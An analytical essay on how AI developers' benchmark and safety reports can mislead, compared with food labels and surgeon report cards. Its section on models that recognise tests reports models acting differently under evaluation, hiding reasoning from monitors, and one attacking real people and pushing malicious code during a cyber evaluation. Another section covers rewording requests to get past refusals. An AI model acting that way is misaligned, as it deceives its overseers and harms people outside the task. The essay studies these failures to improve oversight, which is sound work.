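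AI companies increasingly write the tests used to compare their models. Of the people who created the benchmarks in the collection, 43.9 percent worked in industry and 39.0 percent in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3 percent. Industry researchers may know best what customers need from a model, but they also know their own models' strengths and could design tests that favor them.

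### Settings and rivals

Two developers who report the same benchmark may have run it differently, for example by allowing the model a different number of attempts at each question. A model that answers each question correctly 60 percent of the time, independently on every attempt, scores 60 percent with one attempt. If it gets five attempts and submits its most common answer, it scores at least 68 percent. If a question counts as solved when any of the five attempts is right, it scores 99 percent. In practice, attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the gains are smaller, but they can still exceed the gap between competing models.

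Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 shows how much can depend on this. Google announced a score of 90.0 percent on MMLU, against 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini had written out its reasoning 32 times for each question and usually submitted the most common answer. GPT-4's figure came from a single answer after five sample questions. Google's technical report gave both models' scores under both methods:

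| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer after five samples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

The headline compared Gemini's score with the second method (lower left) to the other model's score with the first (upper right). When both models were tested with the same method, Gemini led by 2.7 points with the second and trailed by 2.7 with the first. Google had labeled the methods in the announcement, so a careful reader could see that they differed, but had to open the technical report to learn that the ranking depended on the method.

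Access to tools affects scores at least as much. In July 2025 xAI reported that its Grok 4 model scored 25.4 percent without tools and 38.6 percent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. A more expensive version that runs several copies of the model in parallel scored 44.4 percent. The first figure is the most relevant to a buyer whose employees can't give the model internet access.

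A firm can also make its model look better by comparing models at different levels of reasoning effort. Many models have a setting that controls how much they work through a problem before answering, and higher settings take longer and cost more. If model A scores 70 percent at medium effort and 78 percent at maximum, while model B scores 73 and 79, B is better at both settings. But a chart that shows A at maximum and B at medium would put A five points ahead.

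A benchmark score can depend on which problems the company counts. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. It had left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems. OpenAI disclosed this and said the score would be 52.1 percent if those problems counted as failures.

A developer may have good reasons for an uneven comparison. It often has to use a rival's published score, because running every competitor's model is expensive and the rival may know best how to prompt its own model. If the developer runs the rival's model, it has little reason to spend weeks improving the prompt. Readers can allow for such differences only if they know the settings, and they seldom do. Reuel and colleagues found basic settings missing from nearly all the results they collected. In cases where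 both the developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' records had 16.6 percent of the basic settings filled in, and the developers' records had none. Some of those settings may be in a footnote that never made it into the database, but a reader who relies on the database can't tell.

### An independent check of published scores

The evidence so far concerns choices developers make about true results, but Epoch AI looked for signs that the results themselves were wrong. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best model it had tested on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, and compared the published score with the one Epoch measured. The last column below shows the smallest difference, in points, that would have been significant in Epoch's test.

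| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

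None of the differences is statistically significant. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, possibly because of slightly generous settings. But the seven scores that developers published themselves are only 1.1 points higher on average, which could easily also be chance. If a developer had invented its scores, or taken the majority answer from many attempts without disclosing it, the difference would probably have been larger. Outright falsification seems to be rare, at least on this benchmark.

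The check is less sensitive to small exaggerations. Both parties used the same 198 questions, but Epoch's margins are about as wide as if each had drawn its own set. A developer could have overstated its score by three points without failing the check.

Epoch's testing also can't detect contamination. If a model has memorized some of the answers, it will recall them for Epoch just as it did for its developer. The 43.4 percent score that the Soofi team withdrew would probably have passed, because the model did answer that share of the questions correctly.

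Selection can also go undetected in Epoch's check, depending on whether the developer chose among runs or among versions of the model. If a developer ran one model ten times and published the best run, Epoch's own runs would tend to score lower. If it trained ten versions and kept the one that happened to suit these 198 questions, Epoch would get a similarly high score from that version unless it used new questions.

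This kind of comparison also requires a published score. Mistral had not reported a GPQA result for its model, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that Mistral had endorsed.

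## Safety results in AI model reports

A developer wants its model to score high on a coding benchmark but low on a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon. A narrow or badly run test of a dangerous ability usually gives a lower score, which benefits the developer. The same is true of tests that count how often a model misbehaves.

The value of a reassuring result depends on how often the test would miss a dangerous model. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm, and readers initially see a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability.

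| Share of dangerous models the test misses | Chance the model is dangerous after a reassuring result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |

The worst of these tests hardly changes the odds, and readers can't tell from the score alone which row they are in. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not good enough to rule out a given harmful ability, and most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks.

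### What the laws fix

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, as Chae and colleagues note. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new model. The report covers the model's abilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, outside evaluations and safeguards, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers also send summaries of some risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the official digest on CalMatters.

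New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

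The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. The code gives more detail on how they should test.

| | Fixed | Defined by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Topics to cover, meaning of "catastrophic risk", deadline for reporting incidents | Tests, settings, danger thresholds |
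| New York, RAISE Act | Duty to publish a framework, deadline for reporting incidents | Tests, settings, danger thresholds |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Tests, settings, danger thresholds |
| EU code of practice | Four risks to assess, a general standard for elicitation, outside evaluators in most cases | Specific tests, danger levels |

None of the four has a measurement rule like the one for sodium. Developers' thresholds don't even have to be numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, which uses qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts".

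California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer can't legally invent a result. A true result from a weak test is harder to challenge. The Illinois audits may help, depending on what the auditors check. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework would notice if the developer skipped a promised test, but not if the promised test was too weak.

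Under the EU code, the full model report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) criticizes recent legislation for increasingly relying on confidential disclosure. Regulators may learn more because developers can give them details that would be dangerous to publish, but outside researchers can't check the developers' work.

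### Tests that hide progress

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the chemical and biological tests in three model reports from spring 2025. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

One of the tests asks models to find out what went wrong in a virology experiment. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. SecureBio later ran that version on o3 and on OpenAI's older o1:

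| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, run by OpenAI | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers, run by SecureBio | 35% | 44% |

In OpenAI's version, the new model looked no better at virology than the old one. Both may have reached the highest score the easier format could meaningfully measure. This doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding anything, because it had disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. For a different biology test, OpenAI made the format harder and explained the change clearly.

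Leaving out a comparison can also make a result look harmless. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which favors the model in that comparison. But a reader who saw only Google's chart would not have learned that the model was near expert level.

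### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do, such as by improving the instructions, providing better tools or allowing more attempts. If the tester gives up early, the model may look harmless even though a determined user could get it to do much more.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in June 2025, collects cases where the same model or test gave very different results:

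| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | The tester |
| AI research tasks, Google DeepMind's model | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | Several attempts instead of one |
| One set of cyberattack tests, first run by Meta | 5% | 100% | Better elicitation by other researchers |

Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's own test. Changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and there may have been a good reason for the gap. AI Lab Watch admits that it picked striking examples, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison.

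Meta said its test results ruled out dangerous cyber abilities. It was right that the model didn't have them, and AI Lab Watch agrees, but the test was poor. It would have led Meta to the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

Training can also lower a model's score. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test of dangerous knowledge by declining to answer, even though someone who gets around the refusals could still obtain that knowledge. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a version without most of the refusal training. Anthropic did this when it tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model.

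None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined fully described the elicitation. Some details could help attackers or competitors, so Reed and colleagues suggest that developers give those details to an independent party, who can then confirm publicly that the tests followed good practice.

### Refusals that depend on wording

A developer that trains a model to refuse requests phrased like those in a public safety test will improve the model's score, even if the model still complies with the same requests when they are worded differently.

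In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion tested how rewording harmful requests affected whether OpenAI's GPT-4o complied. It complied with 1 percent of the requests when they asked directly. When they tried up to 20 simple rewordings of each request, it complied at least once with 88 percent. The extra attempts explain only part of the increase. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would have succeeded for about 18 percent of the requests.

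The experiment doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o for the test. Ordinary refusal training could have the same effect if most of its examples were phrased in a similar way. Either way, the refusal rate in a model report may be a poor guide to how the model responds to requests in a different style.

### The version tested and the version sold

Developers often run safety tests on an early version of a model because they need the results before release. They can also change the model after release, or change the filters and hidden instructions around it, without changing its name.

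Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked whether outsiders could connect published safety results to the model that customers actually use. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models:

| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model versions | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Instructions for choosing one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
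| A central list showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the model in use is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

The last row doesn't mean that any company sold a different model from the one it tested. Abraham and Bucknall could see only public documents and the models' ordinary responses, and one person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. A car buyer can send a car to an independent laboratory, but six of the nine AI companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside testing.

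Since May 2024, DeepSeek has sold access to several successive models under the name "deepseek-chat". Customers could learn of an upgrade from its changelog, but a safety result for "deepseek-chat" without a date would not show which model was tested.

Testing before release creates a similar gap. METR (2026) contributed a summary to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9. METR's observations were from September 23 and covered a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". The summary gives that date, which shows readers the gap of almost seven weeks but not how much the model changed during it.

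The law may not make clear when a developer has to test a model again. Abraham and Bucknall found that the EU code and similar frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. A developer that adjusts the model a little every week could argue that no single change was large enough.

### Tests and caveats that disappear

A developer can stop using a test when the results become awkward, or keep the test and drop a warning about it. AI Lab Watch found that Anthropic had dropped such a warning. In early 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had done so well on a biology test that the test could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Its report on the Claude 4 models a few months later did not repeat the warning and stated only that the models were below the threshold.

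Anthropic had also planned to give models ten attempts at each AI research task and count one success as a pass. It reasoned that developers could probably improve a model that succeeded a tenth of the time until it succeeded much more often. It later reported results from a single attempt. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of passing under the first rule and 10 percent under the second.

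A test may be changed for ordinary reasons, such as every new model getting nearly full marks, or because it is dangerous to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests before resuming most of them. The new results may not be comparable with the old ones, but the risk justified the change. Developers that change a test can help readers by explaining why and, where possible, running both versions on the same model.

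### Safety scores that track ability

Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced the use of "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety. They combined many models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of ability, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Several correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Its rank correlation with general ability was about 0.8, so ability accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in the models' ranks. On some other tests, including one of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

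Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 80 on a safety benchmark, up from 70 for the old one. If other models as capable as the new one usually score 79, probably only one of the ten points comes from work on safety. The other nine may still benefit users, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better whatever the cause, but they aren't evidence that the developer has become better at making a powerful model safe.

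OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 gave both the share of correct answers and the share of made-up answers on a set of questions about public figures. o3 answered 59 percent correctly, against 47 percent for o1, but it also made up answers to 33 percent, against 16 percent for o1. If OpenAI had published only the share of correct answers, o3 would have looked more trustworthy.

A related objection concerns agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), which cites Ren and colleagues, argues that a model's written answers do not measure how safely it acts.

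### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognized an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognize a safety test without anyone intending it, because its training data includes descriptions of such tests and the tests often look artificial. If the model then behaves better during the test than it otherwise would, the report will overstate its safety even if the developer has been honest.

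AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning during AISI's tests that evaluators were reading it. The article also reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

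A model can wonder whether it is in a test and still behave as usual. Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2 therefore looked for cases in which the suspicion affected what the model did. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice:

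| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The 43 percent and AISI's 96 percent come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't conflict. cheema complains that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

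When a model behaves better on tasks it suspects are tests, its measured rate of misbehavior depends heavily on how many tests it suspects. For example, a model might misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks but in only 1 percent of tasks it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96 percent of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 5, or about 1.2 percent, and a reader would think it misbehaves about a quarter as often as it does. If it suspects 43 percent of them, the measured rate will be about 3.3 percent.

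Looking only at cases where the model did not suspect a test may not correct for this, because too few cases may be left. If the model suspects a test in 96 percent of 500 cases, only 20 remain. A model that misbehaves 5 percent of the time has about a 36 percent chance of getting through those 20 without a lapse. The remaining cases may also be unusual in other ways.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behavior worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would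 harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models. It recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated, since the model could make the same mistake outside a test.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains it. A better score is consistent with both explanations, but they have very different implications for how the models will behave in ordinary use.

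### Unfavorable results that developers publish

Developers do publish results that make them look bad. An outside firm ran a study of Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite model with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below Amazon's overall danger threshold but gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. Amazon published the finding and added safeguards, as *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) explains.

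In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 disclosed that the model refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards in its products, which would tend to make the model look worse than what customers use.

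These disclosures are good evidence that developers don't hide everything unwelcome. But they don't show how much remains unpublished, and an unfavorable result may do a developer little harm if it doesn't delay the release.

Some secrecy is also necessary. A published set of questions about biological weapons could help an attacker or end up in later models' training data. But Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described one private test only as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps for producing them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or difficult reasoning. They suggest publishing one example with the dangerous parts removed, which would reveal little and make the score much easier to interpret.

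### Whether the results support the conclusions

AI Lab Watch reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the company's four biology tests, and it did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test could barely measure further improvement. OpenAI still judged that the model was only on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That judgment may have been correct, since answering questions is easier than making a weapon, but OpenAI did not explain how it followed from the scores.

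A developer can close this gap by stating what results would have led it to the opposite conclusion. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined did so in concrete terms. Anthropic came closest by giving thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain how they combined into a decision. The problem remained in November 2026, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He agreed that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but wanted to know what number would have put it there.

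METR has done more detailed reviews with access to unpublished material. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of people who used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

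All 18 people in Anthropic's earlier survey on Opus 4.5 answered "no", but up to about 15 percent of similar users might still answer "yes". METR also thought the argument overlooked the danger from models that greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field.

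METR (2026) reached a similar result in March when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Developers don't have that kind of evidence when they are deciding whether to release a model.

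Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also updated the threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in force at the time. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

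## Whether labels still help once firms respond

Mexico's pension fee index misranked firms for many workers, but at first it still helped more workers switch to a cheaper firm. A government deciding whether to keep a label like this has to compare it with having no label, because no perfect label is available.

It is difficult to compare outcomes with and without a label because nobody can observe what firms would have sold and buyers would have chosen in the same years without it. Researchers get closest by comparing the periods before and after a label is introduced, or places that introduced one with places that didn't.

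### Sixty studies of food labels

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 60 studies that tested nutrition labels on packages, menus and store shelves in 11 countries.

| What changed | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |
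| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Vegetables people ate | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |

Tufts University's *Front and center* (2018) reports that labels had no significant effect on the calories, saturated fat, sugar or fiber in products, though few studies looked at this. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, pointed out that trans fat and sodium are both additives, which companies may find easier to change. A baker can swap one fat for another, but can't cut a cookie's calories by much without making a different product.

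The trans fat result is the most striking because trans fat fell substantially even though US makers could print 0 grams for anything under half a gram per serving. If a study took its figures from labels, some of the measured fall could be rounding. But blood tests don't depend on serving sizes, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) cites a study that found significantly lower levels of trans fat in the blood of white American adults after the labeling rule. It also cites the food industry's estimate that it had cut trans fat in foods by 86 percent by 2015. Labeling can't explain the whole decline, since trans fat was also getting bad publicity and some cities were banning it from restaurants.

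The other results also need some caution. Many of the studies were not randomized, and the restaurant studies often covered a single meal. Too few measured obesity or other health outcomes to show whether labels made anyone healthier. Shangguan and colleagues searched for studies in 2014, two years before Chile introduced its warnings.

### Chile's warning symbols

Since June 2016, Chile has required packaged food to carry a separate warning symbol for each of sugar, calories, sodium and saturated fat that exceeds a set limit. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. Stricter limits followed in 2018 and 2019. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied the effect on breakfast cereal, using the purchases of 524,000 regular customers at Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer.

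In 2016, 27 cereals were above the sugar cut-off. By 2018, nine of them had dropped below it, and six of those nine contained between 20 and 22.5 grams of sugar. Of 55 cereals above the calorie cut-off, 13 dropped below it, eight of them only just.

Cereals bunched at the sugar cut-off, as happened with car mileage, but bunching shows only where products end up, not how far they moved. These cereals had lost an average of 8.2 grams of sugar per 100 grams. Across all cereals, weighted by earlier sales, sugar fell by 11.5 percent and calories by 2.8 percent.

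Companies made real reductions partly because they had few other ways to avoid a warning. The cut-offs apply to 100 grams of food, so a smaller serving doesn't help, and Barahona and colleagues found no sign that companies had changed package sizes. Companies could also replace sugar without noticeably changing the taste, at a cost of about 4 percent of the average price of cereal. Some of the reformulation may be a response to other parts of the same law, which banned the sale of products with warnings in schools and restricted advertising them to children.

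Shoppers responded too, and sales of cereals with warnings fell by 26 percent relative to cereals without them. Part of that gap is double counting, because a shopper who switches from one group to the other lowers the first group's sales and raises the second's. The drop was largest, at about 40 percent, for cereals that people had believed were low in calories. For cereals already known to be high in calories, the drop faded within six months. The researchers measured these beliefs in Argentina, which had no such warnings at the time.

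To estimate what all this was worth to shoppers, Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market. It values healthier cereal at what shoppers seem willing to pay for it, and subtracts higher prices and any loss of taste. They then ran the model with different limits on how companies could respond:

| What companies can change | Average gain per shopper per year, compared with no warnings |
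|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.27 |
| Prices | $0.25 |
| Prices and recipes | $0.46 |

The last figure is 1.8 percent of what shoppers spent on cereal and 70 percent higher than the first, so the companies' efforts to avoid the warnings made the label more valuable. The label was a modest success compared with no label, but it delivered only 8 percent of the gain that shoppers would get from knowing exactly what was in every cereal. That implies perfect information would be worth nearly $6 a year.

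Bunching just under the cut-off made the warnings less informative. The average cereal without a warning contained more sugar, which in the full model outweighed the benefit of the lower-sugar recipes, so the health gain came from calories. Interviews also suggested that shoppers did not realize companies might be aiming for the cut-offs. Someone who took a missing warning to mean "low in sugar" could have bought a cereal that was more than a fifth sugar.

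In a simpler version of the model, the best sugar cut-off for a warning was 16.5 grams per 100 grams if companies did not respond, because shoppers learned the most from the label at that level. When companies could respond, the best cut-off fell to 8.5 grams. Shoppers gained 20 percent more at that cut-off than at 16.5 grams, because companies had to remove more sugar to avoid a warning.

The effects went beyond cereal. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, found that sugar per dollar of food bought at Walmart in Chile fell by 9 percent, and calories per dollar by 6 percent. The results were similar by weight and volume, so higher prices don't explain them. But every store in the country got the warnings at about the same time, so there were no stores without warnings to compare against.

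How much companies changed their recipes depended on the food. Nearly all the yogurts above the sugar cut-off dropped below it, compared with fewer than a tenth of the cookies. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar gives a cookie its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. The warnings did little to help someone choose between two chocolate bars, because both had them. Categories in which nearly all products or almost none had a warning made up 59 percent of spending.

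Reyes, Taillie and colleagues found that the share of products nationwide above at least one cut-off fell from 51 to 44 percent after the law's first phase (*Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, 2020).

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients for each hospital and surgeon. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, but a surgeon who examines a patient has information about the patient that the states' data lack.

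Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients whose records look the same, but can tell that half have a 2 percent risk of dying after the operation and the other half an 8 percent risk. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about five patients die. If the surgeon turns away the higher-risk half, and 16 percent of them die without surgery, about nine patients die in total. The report card includes only the one who died after surgery, so the reported death rate falls from 5 to 2 percent.

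Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this kind of selection in the 1987 to 1994 records of Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. They followed about 1.8 million heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital costs in the previous year.

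Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states, while heart attack patients did not. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass rose, but only among the healthier ones. Among sicker patients, those who had been in the hospital the year before their heart attack, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points; the national average for all heart attack patients was 9.4 percent in 1994. Repeat heart attacks also became more common in this group. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because the increase among sicker patients was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

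Among patients who had surgery, however, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier studies had looked only at these patients and credited the report cards with improving care. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to doctors and hospitals choosing healthier patients.

One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, and the researchers used teaching status as a rough sign of quality. But they concluded that the report cards left patients worse off overall. Hospital spending on heart attack patients also rose by about 4 percent, although the increase was smaller and not statistically significant when they compared the two states only with neighboring states. The study covers at most the first four years, and weak surgeons may have improved or stopped operating after that.

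### Three conditions

The benefit of a label over having no label can be written as *rd* − *h* + *c*, where *d* is what the reported improvement would be worth if all of it were real, *r* is the share that is real, *h* is the harm to traits the label leaves out, and *c* is the gain from readers' changed choices. The last term is negative if the label leads readers to choose worse.

A firm will usually start with the cheapest way to improve its reported number, so *r* depends on whether that method also improves the product. A Chilean yogurt maker took out sugar, which made the yogurt healthier. Some surgeons turned away patients and cigarette makers put holes in their filters, which didn't make the surgery better or the cigarettes safer.

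The harm *h* depends on what else a firm can make worse without the label showing it. The surgeons' report cards left out patients who had no operation, and those patients bore most of the harm. In Chile, harm of this kind would most likely come from artificial and other low-calorie sweeteners. Rebolledo, Bercholz and colleagues (2022) note in *Did the sweetness of beverages change* that sugar in drinks fell after the law while the use of these sweeteners rose. *Maternal consumption and perinatal exposure to non-nutritive sweeteners* reports that 815 of 1,489 foods and drinks in Santiago contained at least one. The cereal model treats sweeteners as harmless, so any damage they do to health would have to be subtracted from the 46 cents. Companies mostly did not cut one of the four reported items by raising another.

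Whether *c* is positive depends on what readers would have used instead of the label. A label that identifies the better of two products 60 percent of the time helps someone who would otherwise guess, but hurts someone who would otherwise use a method that works 70 percent of the time. A smoker who switched to "light" cigarettes instead of quitting was worse off for trusting the label's figure, even if it was no less accurate than a guess.

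### Applying the conditions to AI model reports

Without model reports, buyers would have to choose an AI model based on its advertising, its reputation and their own trials. Even a flawed report can help them choose better, but the three conditions suggest some scores will help more than others.

Coding benchmarks meet the first condition fairly well. Practice for them can carry over to new problems, as it did for Olmo 3, so a developer trying to raise a coding score will probably make a more useful product. Practice on GPQA's questions is much less useful. Tests of dangerous abilities meet the condition least well, because the easiest way to get a reassuring result is to test less thoroughly.

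Harm can also shift to outcomes that a score doesn't measure. An AI model can do what the surgeons did if its report gives accuracy only for the questions it answered. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 75 right. A new version declines 30 of the hardest and gets 63 of the other 70 right. Its reported accuracy rises from 75 to 90 percent, although it answers 12 fewer questions correctly. Declining can help users, who are often better off with no answer than with a wrong one, but the report should also show how many questions the model declined.

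The third condition is the hardest to judge, because there is much less evidence about the readers of model reports than about cereal shoppers. Studies by Chae and colleagues, Reuel and colleagues, and Baack and colleagues examined what developers publish, but they don't show whether this information leads buyers to choose better models or regulators to make better decisions. A model's rank correlates with its commercial adoption, but a good model could rank highly and attract customers even if no customer looked at the ranking.

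Trusting safety results too much could do harm, because a regulator who mistakes a weak test for a thorough one may drop a safeguard that was worth keeping. METR avoided this mistake in its reviews of Claude Opus 4.6, but it had unpublished material and the expertise to judge it, so its caution is weak evidence of how other readers behave.

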